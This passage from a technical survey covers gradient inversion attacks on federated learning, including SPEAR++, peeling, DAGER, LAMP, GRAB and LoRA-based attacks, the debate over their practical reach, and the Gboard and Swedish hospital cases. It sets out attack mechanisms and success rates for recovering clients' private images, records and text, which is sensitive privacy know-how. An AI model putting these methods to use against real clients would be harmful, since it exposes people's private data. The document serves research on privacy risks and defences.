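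*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random picks with an optimisation. It searches for vectors q of length 1 that minimise the sum of the absolute values in Lq, which favours results with many zeros. This problem is known as dictionary learning, and the computation needed to solve it grows much more slowly with batch size than it does with random picks. With 1,000 neurons and a million random starting points, the attack recovered every CIFAR-10 batch of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150 but only 7% of batches of 210. A different optimiser raised that 7% to 77%.

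The attack also worked on FedAvg updates. When a client trained for 15 passes over 150 images in batches of 30, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, though success required a PSNR of only 25 decibels instead of 90. Both versions require the batch to be smaller than the number of values in each input. Images easily meet this condition, but a table with ten columns would limit the attacker to batches of fewer than about ten records.

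### Peeling a batch one example at a time

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack repeats the subtraction from the worked example. The server recovers every isolated example and subtracts its contribution from the gradient. Some neurons that had responded to several examples now have only one left, so the server can recover those examples and subtract their contributions too.

The procedure comes from erasure codes, which let a receiver rebuild a file when part of the transmission is lost. In a Luby transform code, the sender divides the file into blocks and combines a random selection of them into each packet. The receiver finds a packet with only one block, removes that block from every other packet containing it, and repeats. In the attack, the examples correspond to blocks and the neurons to packets. This peeling also overcomes the convex-hull limit, because removing the outer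 points turns inner ones into vertices, just as the middle point of the square is easy to isolate once the corners are gone.

The table gives the average share of each batch that the attack recovered from an honestly initialised network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
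| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A passive server can thus recover 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images, but the success rate depends on the dataset and drops sharply above a certain batch size. In one run with a batch of 256, the server recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive rounds of subtraction, and then no isolated examples remained. Coding theory gives guarantees against such stalls when the sender mixes blocks at random, but they don't apply here because the data determine which examples each neuron mixes. Atypical examples, such as unusually dark photographs, are at greater risk than typical ones because they activate neurons that rarely respond to anything else, so the server recovers them first.

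An active server can prolong the peeling. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjust the biases so that the number of examples per neuron follows a distribution that works well for Luby transform codes. On ImageNet, this recovered 98% of a batch of 300 examples without outside data. On HARUS, the server recovered complete batches of up to 512 examples when it had one extra batch of similar data to set the biases.

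The attack works only if the network begins with a fully connected ReLU layer, which rules out ordinary convolutional networks, and the client sends the gradient of a single FedSGD batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers and FedAvg to future work. Their passive tests used freshly initialised weights, so the results don't show how well peeling works later in training. The tests also used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the arithmetic usually used to train neural networks. Less precise gradients might stop the peeling sooner, since each subtraction depends on the ones before it.

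### Recovering records that no one can check by eye

An active server that can query the same client repeatedly can recover much larger batches. Like the imprint module, Diana and colleagues' 2025 attack gives many neurons the same weights and different thresholds, but the server doesn't need to know the data distribution in advance. After each round, the server drops the empty slices and divides the others further. The attack recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples exactly.

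The server can't determine whether a slice contains one example or several, so it keeps dividing until the slices reach a width chosen in advance. If two examples lie closer together than that width, the server gets a mixture of them. A person can often recognise a mixture of two photographs, but a mixture of two income records may look like a genuine record.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a test that certifies when a slice contains a single record. The difference between the gradients at the slice's two boundaries is a weighted sum of the records inside. Before the next round, the server changes the parameters of the later layers, which changes the weights in this sum. If the slice contains only x₁ = (1, 2), the sum might change from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.3, 0.6), which points in the same direction. If it contains both x₁ and x₂ = (3, 1), and their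 weights change from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.3, the sum changes direction, from (1.4, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.9). The full test also handles slices that the server has divided into several parts. It assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

They tried the attack on 2,048 income records from a US census survey, with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. It recovered all the records in 11 rounds and certified them in round 12, without producing a false record at any point. The 2025 attack took 20 rounds, even when Diana and colleagues gave it the ideal slice width. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 correct records, more than the new attack had by then. But it had also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were which. When the slices were too wide, about 8% of its reconstructions remained false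 no matter how long it ran.

The new attack also recovers the value the model is learning to predict, in this case income. But the client has to compute its gradient on the same complete dataset in every round and accept altered parameters about a dozen times. This is more plausible for a hospital that takes part throughout training than for a phone that may join only once.

### When the fully connected layer comes later

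Most image networks begin with convolutional layers and have fully connected layers only near the end. In these networks, the ratio gives the activations entering the fully connected layer, and the attacker still has to reconstruct the picture from them. Dimitrov and colleagues tried this passively on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, with batches of 16 ImageNet photographs. The recovered activations nearly matched the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.984. The final pictures were far from exact, but they were better than those from gradient matching alone, with an LPIPS of 0.36 against 0.56 (lower is better).

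In ARES, an attack by Gong and colleagues, an active server prepares the network to make this last step easier. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights, sets the later ones to pass their input on unchanged, and uses thresholds in the fully connected layer to separate the examples. There are usually fewer useful activations than pixels, so many images could fit the activations. ARES looks for one that fits and has as few frequency components as possible, because a few components describe most of a natural image. JPEG compression relies on the same property.

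On a four-layer convolutional network, ARES reconstructed ImageNet batches of 32 with an average PSNR of 105 decibels and batches of 256 with an average of 42 decibels. Fowl and colleagues' method reached 17 and 15 decibels, but it works best when it can add its own layer at the front of the network, which Gong and colleagues did not allow. ARES leaves the architecture unchanged, and Gong and colleagues argue that clients don't know how the server sets the parameters. But a convolutional filter that only copies its input consists of a single 1 surrounded by zeros, so a client that looked at the parameters could easily spot it.

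### What the mixtures reveal

When several examples activate a neuron, the ratio still contains information about them. In the worked example, neuron B's mixture (2.33, 1.33) is one third of x₁ plus two thirds of x₂, so it lies on the straight line through the two. The coefficients in a ratio always add up to 1, so for a batch of three, all the ratios lie on the plane through the three inputs. Larger batches have a higher-dimensional equivalent, called the affine hull. With ratios from enough neurons, the attacker can calculate this surface, and the true inputs must lie on it. This doesn't require ReLU or a neuron that only one example activates.

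Bouros and Liavas add this constraint to Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, either by searching only on the surface or by penalising distance from it. They compare both versions with plain gradient matching and with the Cocktail Party Attack, an earlier method that treats the inputs as mixed signals and separates them statistically. The table gives LPIPS scores for batches of 128, averaged over five batches. LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that lets a fraction of each negative value through, so no neuron is completely inactive.

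| Dataset and activation | Gradient matching | Cocktail Party | With affine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 0.565 | 0.517 | 0.474 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LeakyReLU | 0.406 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | 0.726 | 0.275 | 0.664 |

The penalty helped greatly in the second row and did little in the third. Bouros and Liavas apply the constraint at every layer. In the ReLU network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to calculate the surface there. On VGG-16, where they measured only how well each attack recovered activations, the Cocktail Party Attack did better at every batch size above 16 unless the attacker knew the labels.

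The constrained search also tends to find some images twice and miss others. Bouros and Liavas reduced this problem by having the attacker assume a larger batch than the real one. For a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, assuming 32 improved LPIPS from 0.161 to 0.034. This score counts only the best 16 reconstructions, so a real attacker would still have to recognise and discard the rest.

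## Recovering text from the gradients of language models

Gradient matching improves a guess in small steps, which works for pixels because a pixel can become slightly brighter. But a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". With GPT-2, there are 50,257 possible tokens at every position.

Attackers can search over vectors instead. A language model first replaces each token with a row from its embedding table, and in the smallest GPT-2 each row has 768 numbers. (These token vectors are parameters of the model, unlike the embeddings of whole passages in a vector database.) The attacker starts from random vectors, adjusts them so that their gradient matches the shared one, and finally replaces each vector with the nearest row of the table. Zhu and colleagues did this in their 2019 paper. However, the search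 can stop where the nearest token is wrong, and it often finds the right tokens in the wrong order. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, tried the method on single sentences with GPT-2 and got gibberish, although a good starting guess helped.

A fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker, who can test every token in it one by one, whereas there are too many possible images to test them all.

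### What the embedding table reveals

The gradient of the embedding table shows which tokens are in a batch. If a token doesn't occur, the model never looks up its row, so changing that row wouldn't change the error, and the row's gradient is zero. The attacker only has to list the rows with nonzero gradients. Modern models can have the same leak that McMahan and colleagues described in their footnote. GPT-2 also uses the table to score possible next tokens, which gives every row some gradient, so with such models the attacker must separate the contributions of the two uses.

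In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a batch of two sentences, one about a cat chasing a mouse and the other about sleeping dogs, produces this list of tokens: "Let", "The", "cat", "chases", "dogs", "lie", "mouse", "sleeping", "the" and a full stop. The list doesn't show how often each token occurs, which sentence it belongs to or where it appears. A similar table for positions shows the length of the longest sentence.

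Clients can remove this leak by freezing the embedding table, leaving it unchanged during training and sending no gradient for it. Gupta and colleagues measured how freezing affects perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. When they trained the public GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, freezing raised the perplexity only from 11.40 to 11.48. When they trained from scratch, it rose from 27 to 119, because the table kept its random initial values. Freezing is therefore a precaution that does little harm to performance when training starts from a pretrained model, but it stops only the attacks that need the list of tokens.

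### Using a language model to find the word order

Two attacks from 2022 used a language model as a prior for word order. In *LAMP*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) observed that "weather is nice." and "nice weather is." can have gradients almost equally far from the client's, though only the first is normal English. Their attack alternates between adjusting the token vectors for 75 steps of ordinary gradient matching and trying 200 random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase. It keeps a rearrangement that lowers a weighted sum of the gradient distance and the text's improbability under GPT-2.

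The attacks targeted BERT, a Google model from 2018, while it learned to judge whether sentences of mostly five to nine words were grammatical. Recovery was measured with ROUGE-1, which is essentially token F1, and ROUGE-2, the same measure for pairs of adjacent words. With one sentence per gradient, Zhu and colleagues' method scored 59.3 on ROUGE-1 and 7.7 on ROUGE-2, while LAMP scored 89.6 and 51.9. When LAMP ran without GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 barely changed (86.7) but its ROUGE-2 fell to 26.6, so GPT-2 mainly helped with word order. On film reviews of 14 to 27 words, LAMP scored only 64.7 and 16.3. The attacker also knew the labels and the exact length of each sentence.

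Gupta and colleagues' attack, FILM, starts from the list of tokens in the embedding table's gradient and builds a sentence from left to right. At each step, it keeps the few dozen most probable partial sentences and extends them with tokens from the list. It then reorders the best result, guided by its probability and the size of its gradient. The probabilities come from the model the clients are training, which may have memorised some of their text. The average ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words in the right order, was 53 after the model had trained on the private data, compared with 41 for the original GPT-2. Further training made this attack stronger, whereas it usually makes images harder to recover.

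FILM recovered parts of sentences from batches of up to 128, but an attacker would struggle to know which parts were correct. For a batch of 16, Gupta and colleagues ran the search 100 times and recovered about a third of the sentences, counting a sentence as recovered if an output had a ROUGE-L above 25. Only 7% of the outputs met that low standard. One private sentence described a man's death in a 1959 plane crash on the way to Bangui. The reconstruction included the crash but dated it to 2015 and changed the destination to Guadalcanal. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) tested FILM on text with planted secrets. The output resembled the training data but contained none of the secrets, perhaps because the search favors text to which the language model assigns high probability, and passwords and account numbers are improbable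 by design.

### Testing each token exactly

*DAGER* (2024), by Petrov and colleagues, presents an attack that uses the first self-attention layer, where tokens exchange information. The attack needs neither a language model nor the embedding table's gradient. The self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a weight matrix. As in SPEAR, each column of the matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, which here are the vectors of the tokens in the batch.

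Suppose each vector has three numbers and the batch contains two tokens, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient's columns might be (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0). Neither column is a token, but both are weighted sums of the two tokens, so they lie on the same plane as the tokens, where the third number is the sum of the first two. The attacker can calculate this plane from the columns and test the whole vocabulary against it. Both private tokens pass, but a token with the vector (1, 1, 1) fails. In a real model, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the plane becomes a subspace with as many dimensions as the batch has tokens. A random vector has practically no chance of lying in it. Because computer arithmetic isn't exact, the attack accepts any vector within a small distance of the subspace.

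GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so the test also reveals the token's position. For a batch of 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens, the test reduced the candidates for the first word from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A second test, on the gradient of the next attention layer, left exactly the 32 correct ones.

The second test also recovers the order of the tokens. GPT-2 and most current chatbots are decoders, in which each token can use information only from the tokens before it. The vector that enters the second layer at position five therefore depends only on the first five tokens. The attacker takes a correct beginning, adds each candidate for the next token, runs the result through the first layer and keeps the candidates that pass the test. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can use information from the whole sentence, so the attacker has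 to guess complete sentences, trying at most ten million combinations for each sentence length.

The main limit is the model's width, which is the length of its token vectors. Once the batch has at least as many tokens as each vector has dimensions, the subspace can fill the whole space and every token passes. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on film reviews, and 64 of these reviews usually contain well over 768 tokens.

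| Model and width | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest (768) | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-2, large (1,280) | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 0 |
| LLaMa-2 7B (4,096) | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

Larger models therefore leak more, because they are wider. The attack also recovered a 512-token passage from a court document perfectly, while LAMP had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1. On BERT, however, the attack's score fell to 37.1 with only eight reviews.

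FedAvg offered little protection. When a client trained for ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four, the attack still scored 95.4 on ROUGE-1. The total change in the first layer's weights is a weighted sum of the same token vectors, so the attacker doesn't need to know the individual steps. This holds only approximately for deeper layers, and a high learning rate lowered the score to 84.2.

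Later work has focused on the width limit. *SOMP* (2026) describes DAGER as unstable when a batch has many tokens, and says its exhaustive search requires a lot of computation. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) considers a malicious client who sees only the combined update of all participants. Such an update easily contains more tokens than the model's width, and in the paper's tests above that limit, earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences.

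### Frozen tables and dropout

Most of these experiments turned off dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step. Dropout prevents a model from relying too heavily on its training data. It also hinders gradient matching because the attacker doesn't know which values the client's computer dropped. Even the correct sentence won't reproduce the client's gradient if the attacker drops different values.

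*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in October 2024) studied training with dropout on and the embedding table frozen. Its attack, GRAB, treats the client's dropout pattern as another unknown, starting with a random pattern and adjusting it together with the token vectors while keeping each entry of the pattern between 0 and 1. Every 2,000 steps, GRAB converts the vectors to tokens and reorders them by trying every recovered token at each position and keeping the four versions of the text whose gradients are closest to the client's. It also tries the padding token, which fills up short sentences in a batch, so it can infer the sentence lengths.

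The table gives scores for single short sentences on BERT under these conditions.

| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 75.9 | 36.4 |
| GRAB without the dropout pattern | 76.9 | 49.5 |
| GRAB | 87.7 | 64.3 |

The first two rows suggest that the new search for word order is better than LAMP's, and the third suggests that guessing the dropout pattern recovers many more words. GRAB's scores fell to about 54 and 31 for a batch of 32. It wasn't given the labels or individual lengths in that test, but providing them made little difference. The paper's headline figure of 92.9% comes from easier tests, with dropout off and a trainable embedding table.

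Clients can't solve the problem by using more dropout. When Feng and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 10% to 40%, the trained model did no better than chance, yet GRAB still recovered much of the text. But their experiments used FedSGD and mostly short sentences, so only some of the test conditions were "practical". They also did not compare GRAB with DAGER, which doesn't use the embedding table's gradient either.

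### Low-rank adapters

Few organisations retrain all the parameters of a large language model. Many use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + AB. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then A is 4,096 × r and B is r × 4,096, where r is called the rank. With a rank of 16, clients train and send 131,072 numbers for this layer instead of 16.8 million. The embedding table is normally frozen too.

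In LoRA fine-tuning, DAGER can test tokens against the gradient of the adapter matrix A, but that gradient has only r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. If the batch has more than r tokens, the columns can't span all the token vectors, and even the private tokens fail the test. Petrov and colleagues scored about 95 on LLaMa-3.1 8B with batches of four reviews and a rank of 256, a rank they call standard. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) put the usual range at 1 to 64 in *MineGrad*, and at those ranks the attack would work on a few sentences at most. Petrov and colleagues also had to train the model for three passes before the attack, because the other adapter matrix, B, usually starts at zero, and A has no gradient until B changes.

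Sami and colleagues avoid the limit with an active server that alters the pretrained model before clients download it. The server gives each position in the text a vector with very large values in two entries that no other position uses. It also sets the layers to pass the tokens on unchanged. Each column of A's gradient is then a weighted sum dominated by the token at one position, so the server can calculate that token's vector. The server can recover up to r tokens from one layer of rank r, so four layers of rank 4 are enough for a 16-token sentence, which the attack recovered almost perfectly from three of four models. With several sentences, a column gives the average of the tokens at one position, and the server searches the vocabulary for tokens that fit. This recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of 8 and between 42% and 52% from batches of 64.

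The altered model predicts the same class for every text, so it is useless for its task. Sami and colleagues reply that the attack needs only one round and that phones often train unattended at night. That may be true of phones, but a hospital that tested the model before using it would notice the fault immediately.

A passive server can also recover text accurately from the gradients of another kind of adapter, a small trainable module that compresses a layer's output to fewer numbers and expands it again. Some systems place one directly after the embedding table, so its inputs are the token vectors. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, use this module's gradient to test which tokens are present. They then assemble sentences word by word, using rules for grammar and meaning, and check them against the gradients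 of adapters in later layers. Their ROUGE scores exceeded 99 for batches of up to 128 on models including Qwen2.5-7B, so freezing the embedding table gives little protection if the next module is trainable. Chen and colleagues say the attack doesn't apply directly to other methods of this kind.

*FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) returns to gradient matching, but uses the subspace of the shared gradients to guide it. Small adapters leave many directions in which a token's vector can change without affecting these gradients, so the attack penalises movement in those directions. The attacking server is passive. Meerza and colleagues report better reconstructions than earlier attacks, including with a version of LoRA designed for federated learning.

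For images, the evidence that plain LoRA leaks is weaker. In Badiya and colleagues' November 2026 study of vision transformers, the generator attack without the server's trainable position vectors reached only 15.8 decibels on single CIFAR-10 images. Reducing the rank to 16 did not protect the clients, since adding the vectors still improved the attack's result by 10.7 decibels. But two attacks without a generator gained little or nothing from the vectors. When clients held 16 images each and took several steps before sending an update, even the generator attack with the vectors stayed below 14 decibels.

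## How far gradient inversion reaches in working federated systems

Two research groups presented opposite conclusions about gradient inversion at a security conference in August 2025. In a survey, Du and colleagues called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in practice. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reconstructed images under conditions drawn from real deployments and concluded that federated learning still leaks private data. Another survey at the conference, *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), counts the attacks among the most critical threats to federated learning.

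### The ladder of assumptions

Du and colleagues rank attacks by what the attacker must know or do. The table includes some attacks that fit their definitions but that they don't discuss.

| Level | What the attacker has | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the size of the inputs and the number of examples | Zhu and colleagues' original search; exact attacks by a passive server |
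| 1 | General knowledge, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar | Geiping and colleagues' search; LAMP for text |
| 2 | The distribution of the client's data | Searches with an image generator |
| 3 | The client's learning rate, batch size, number of passes and optimiser | Attacks that simulate the client's local training |
| 4 | Batch normalisation statistics for the private batch | GradInversion |
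| 5 | The power to alter the model | Trap weights, the imprint module, ARES |

Du and colleagues consider levels 0 and 1 easy to reach. Levels 2 to 4 require strong assumptions, though an attacker can sometimes meet them. For instance, a server that knows its clients hold photographs of faces can train a generator on public face photographs. They regard level 5 as unrealistic because clients could detect it.

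The ladder leaves out what kind of model an attack needs. The exact passive attacks are at level 0, but most of those on images require a network that begins with a fully connected ReLU layer, which is rare in image recognition. SPEAR and the peeling attack have both recovered whole batches passively, although Du and colleagues wrote that algebraic methods can recover only a single image from a shallow network unless the server tampers with the model.

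Unlike Du and colleagues, Fan and colleagues assume that a server would ordinarily know the client's learning rate and batch size, which belong to level 3. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) points out that a FedAvg server must know how many examples each client has, because it weights the updates by that number. In Du and colleagues' tests, knowing these settings made little difference. When a client trained on CIFAR-10 images in ten batches of four, the pixel search produced poor reconstructions either way, with an LPIPS of 0.143 with the settings and 0.145 without them (lower is better).

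### Several local steps

If a client takes one ordinary training step, the server can recover the gradient by dividing the change in the parameters by the learning rate. After several steps, the change is a sum of gradients from different versions of the model.

In the one-parameter model from the first section, w is 3, x is 2, y is 10 and the step size is 0.05. The first gradient is −16, which moves w to 3.8. The second is −9.6, which moves w to 4.28. The server receives only the total change of 1.28. A single step would need a gradient of −25.6 to produce that change, and no input gives that gradient when w is 3 and y is 10. If the server assumes two equal steps, it gets a gradient of −12.8 and an estimate for x of about 2.47 or 0.86. If it instead simulates both steps for each guess of x, x = 2 reproduces the change exactly.

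Simulation becomes harder when the client takes many steps and the order of its batches is unknown. *NL-SME* (2025) approximates the accumulated gradients using two states of the model and reports better reconstructions from multi-step updates on handwritten characters and CIFAR-100.

Both sides of the dispute measured how reconstructions worsen as the client takes more training steps. In Du and colleagues' test, the client trained repeatedly on the same four CIFAR-10 images. Fan and colleagues, who developed the FedLeak attack, gave their client 200 microscope images of lung and colon tissue, at 224×224 pixels. It used a new batch of 16 at each step, so twelve steps covered nearly all the images.

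| Local steps | Pixel search, LPIPS (lower is better) | Generator search, LPIPS | FedLeak, PSNR in decibels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 14.3 |
| 12 | not tested | not tested | 13.6 |

The trends agree, but the two groups define success differently. Du and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable if its LPIPS is above 0.1. FedLeak's average after 12 steps was 0.34, which would clearly fail that test. Fan and colleagues also asked three volunteers whether the reconstructions showed largely the same content as the originals. The volunteers accepted 20.4% of them, compared with 0.35% for an earlier generator attack.

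Diana and colleagues argue that an attack that recovers even 10% of records is a serious threat, but a much smaller one if the attacker can't tell which reconstructions are correct. A reconstructed image may also be recognisable without revealing the private information. Du and colleagues reconstructed photographs of clocks in which the outlines were visible but the time couldn't be read.

Neither study tested as many steps as a large client would take. A client with 10,000 images and a batch size of 16 takes 625 steps in one pass through its data. In Fan and colleagues' system, increasing local training from one step to 12 also lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%.

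### Large batches, late rounds and skip connections

The results conflict more directly when clients send the gradient of a single batch. Du and colleagues tested four attacks on batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32×32 to 512×512. The attacks worked well only on batches of fewer than about 30 images at resolutions below 64×64. Fan and colleagues attacked batches of 64 ImageNet photographs at 224×224 and reached 19.0 decibels, while the earlier generator attack reached 13.0. The limit Du and colleagues found therefore seems to apply to the attacks they tested, not to gradient matching in general.

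FedLeak changes the search in two ways. It compares only the half of the gradient entries that are largest for the dummy batch. It also mixes the slope at the current point with the slope slightly further along, which shortens steps that would overshoot. With 32 CIFAR-10 images, matching half the entries gave 21.3 decibels and matching all of them gave 15.1.

Du and colleagues found a similar effect. Matching only the gradient of one block of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, gave an LPIPS of 0.088, compared with 0.205 for matching the full gradient. The block contained 2.3% of the parameters. This supports Fan and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks failed partly because they searched badly.

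The two groups also disagree about late training rounds. Du and colleagues trained nine networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked them throughout. For one network, VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15. They explain that a trained model's gradient changes more erratically as the input changes, so the search gets stuck. Fan and colleagues attacked at intervals up to round 10,000 and saw little change after the first few rounds. Starting from pretrained weights helped the clients somewhat, lowering the PSNR for 32 tissue images in the first round from 19.6 to 17.7 decibels.

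A network's architecture also affects how well inputs can be reconstructed from its gradients. Many deep networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. During training, the error signal can travel around the layer as well as through it, so the gradients of early layers keep more information about the input. Du and colleagues removed one skip connection at a time from ResNets with 18 and 34 layers. Every removal made the reconstructions worse, and removing connections near the input had the greatest effect. However, deep networks are hard to train without skip connections.

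### Is the information missing, or is the search too weak?

Fan and colleagues believe that the gradient usually determines the images and that better searches will find them. They point out that a ten-layer ResNet for handwritten digits has about 4.9 million parameters, while a batch of 128 digits has about 100,000 pixels, so the gradient gives 48 equations for every unknown pixel. In a smaller network, they found that an older attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. Even the true image with visible noise added had a distance below 0.1, so the attack had stopped well short of a match.

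Counting equations doesn't prove that the solution is unique, since many of the equations may be nearly redundant. Fan and colleagues also cite a uniqueness theorem, but it covers networks that begin with fully connected layers, and they extend it to other networks only by analogy. Badiya and colleagues' near-twins, described earlier, are evidence against that extension.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that gradients often lack the information needed to reconstruct an input. They strengthened Geiping and colleagues' search and attacked five modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one 224×224 photograph per gradient and a known label. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced its reconstruction almost to noise.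 Three object detectors leaked nothing recognisable during normal training.

To find out why the attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each step, they checked whether this move reduced the gradient mismatch more than any of ten random moves of the same size. For the detectors, at least one random move did better in 88–97% of comparisons, so the mismatch gives a search starting from noise almost no guidance towards the true image.

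They also started attacks from the true image mixed with noise, using classifiers adapted to CIFAR-10. With two of the five, they recovered the image from any starting point. With the other three, the result was only as good as the starting image, which suggests that many different images match the gradient about equally well.

These experiments don't settle the dispute, because Valadi and colleagues did not test FedLeak. Fan and colleagues report 15.6 decibels for batches of 32 tissue images on a vision transformer, whereas Valadi and colleagues got noise from a single photograph on the same type of model. Tissue slides tend to have similar colours, which may account for part of the higher score. But Valadi and colleagues used only one target image in each setting.

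The two groups also concentrated on different systems. Fan and colleagues mostly attacked a ten-layer ResNet trained on medical images. Valadi and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover common medical setups, which use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images and so resemble the systems they found vulnerable.

### Text and tables

Du et al. and Valadi et al. studied attacks that search for images, so their results are weak evidence about exact attacks on other data. As described earlier, *SPEAR++* and DAGER still recovered most of their targets after ten or more passes of local training.

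*SOMP* reports similar results for GPT-2 on film reviews. With batches of four, its ROUGE-1 score was 99.1 after two passes, 95.3 after ten and 95.7 after 20. Du and colleagues consider the threat to language models limited, partly because companies pretrain them on batches of millions of tokens. But a client that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may use batches of only a few sentences.

Diana and colleagues dispute the impression that tables are safer than images, but their certified attack requires an active server.

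### What Google's keyboard sends to the server

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is one of the best-documented deployments of federated learning. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted its next-word model from the app and used it to test what an update reveals. The model has a vocabulary of 9,502 words, and its last layer has one bias for each word.

The attack applies Zhao and colleagues' rule for image labels to a next-word model, where the labels are the words the user typed. At each position, the word that comes next adds p − 1 to the gradient of its bias, and every other word adds p, where p is the model's probability for that word. Suppose the model gives "private" a probability of 0.001 at each of six positions, and the user typed it once. Its bias gradient is 0.006 − 1 = −0.994, while an equally improbable word the user didn't type gets +0.006. When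 Suliman and Leith trained the model on "learning online is not so private", exactly those six words had negative bias gradients.

To recover the word order, they had the updated model write sentences using only the recovered words, then kept those whose probability had risen most compared with the original model. They tested 16 to 256 four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages. Word recovery remained accurate with small batches and many local passes. More passes also improved the reconstructed sentences, whereas extra local training usually protects images. The best sentences came after up to 1,000 passes, far more than the single pass that Fan and colleagues found common, but exaggerating the change from a single step sometimes worked too.

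These updates were simulated, and the attack can't recover names or slang outside the vocabulary. It also requires a single person's update. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that hundreds to thousands of phones train the model in each round and upload their updates to a service run by a separate team at Google. The service averages the updates immediately and doesn't log them, so Gboard's engineers can see only the averaged model.

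Without secure aggregation, the service handles each phone's update in readable form, and users depend on Google's access controls and code reviews. By June 2023, Google had launched secure aggregation for a small correction model and for next-word prediction in US English. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that Google had also added differential privacy to all of the keyboard's neural next-word models. The main method adds noise after the updates reach the server, so the noise limits what the finished model reveals but not what the server receives.

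Reconstructing a message would not necessarily reveal who wrote it. Suliman and Leith warn that most of the usage data Google collects from phones contains an identifier that Google can link to the user's account. But Zhang and colleagues say that the credentials in federated learning requests don't identify the device and that the service discards IP addresses before averaging.

### Hospitals and recorded attacks

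Unlike a phone, a hospital may take part in every training round, and it has few partners whose updates could mask its own. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the Swedish data protection authority concluded that each provider's local model weights might contain sensitive information that the other could reconstruct. The project did not continue. With two participants, averaging gives little protection, because each can subtract its own contribution and obtain the other's.

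The pilot used tabular data, so the failed attacks on modern image networks don't show that the pilot was safe. Defences also seem rare in medical research. A review that Fan and colleagues cite covers 89 medical applications of federated learning, and only six used differential privacy.

Du et al., Fan et al., Valadi et al. and Google's papers record no gradient inversion attack on a working system outside research. Suliman and Leith attacked a production model, but with simulated updates, and the Swedish authority assessed a risk without carrying out an attack. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because clients can't notice a passive attack.

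## Training a decoder to turn embeddings back into text

An embedding gives an attacker far fewer numbers than a gradient, only about a thousand for a whole passage. The attacker often can't compute the embedder's derivatives either, because many embedders are paid services that return only the vectors. But an attacker who can query the embedder can embed a large set of texts and use the results to train a second model, a decoder, to turn embeddings back into text.

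### From a bag of words to a fluent guess

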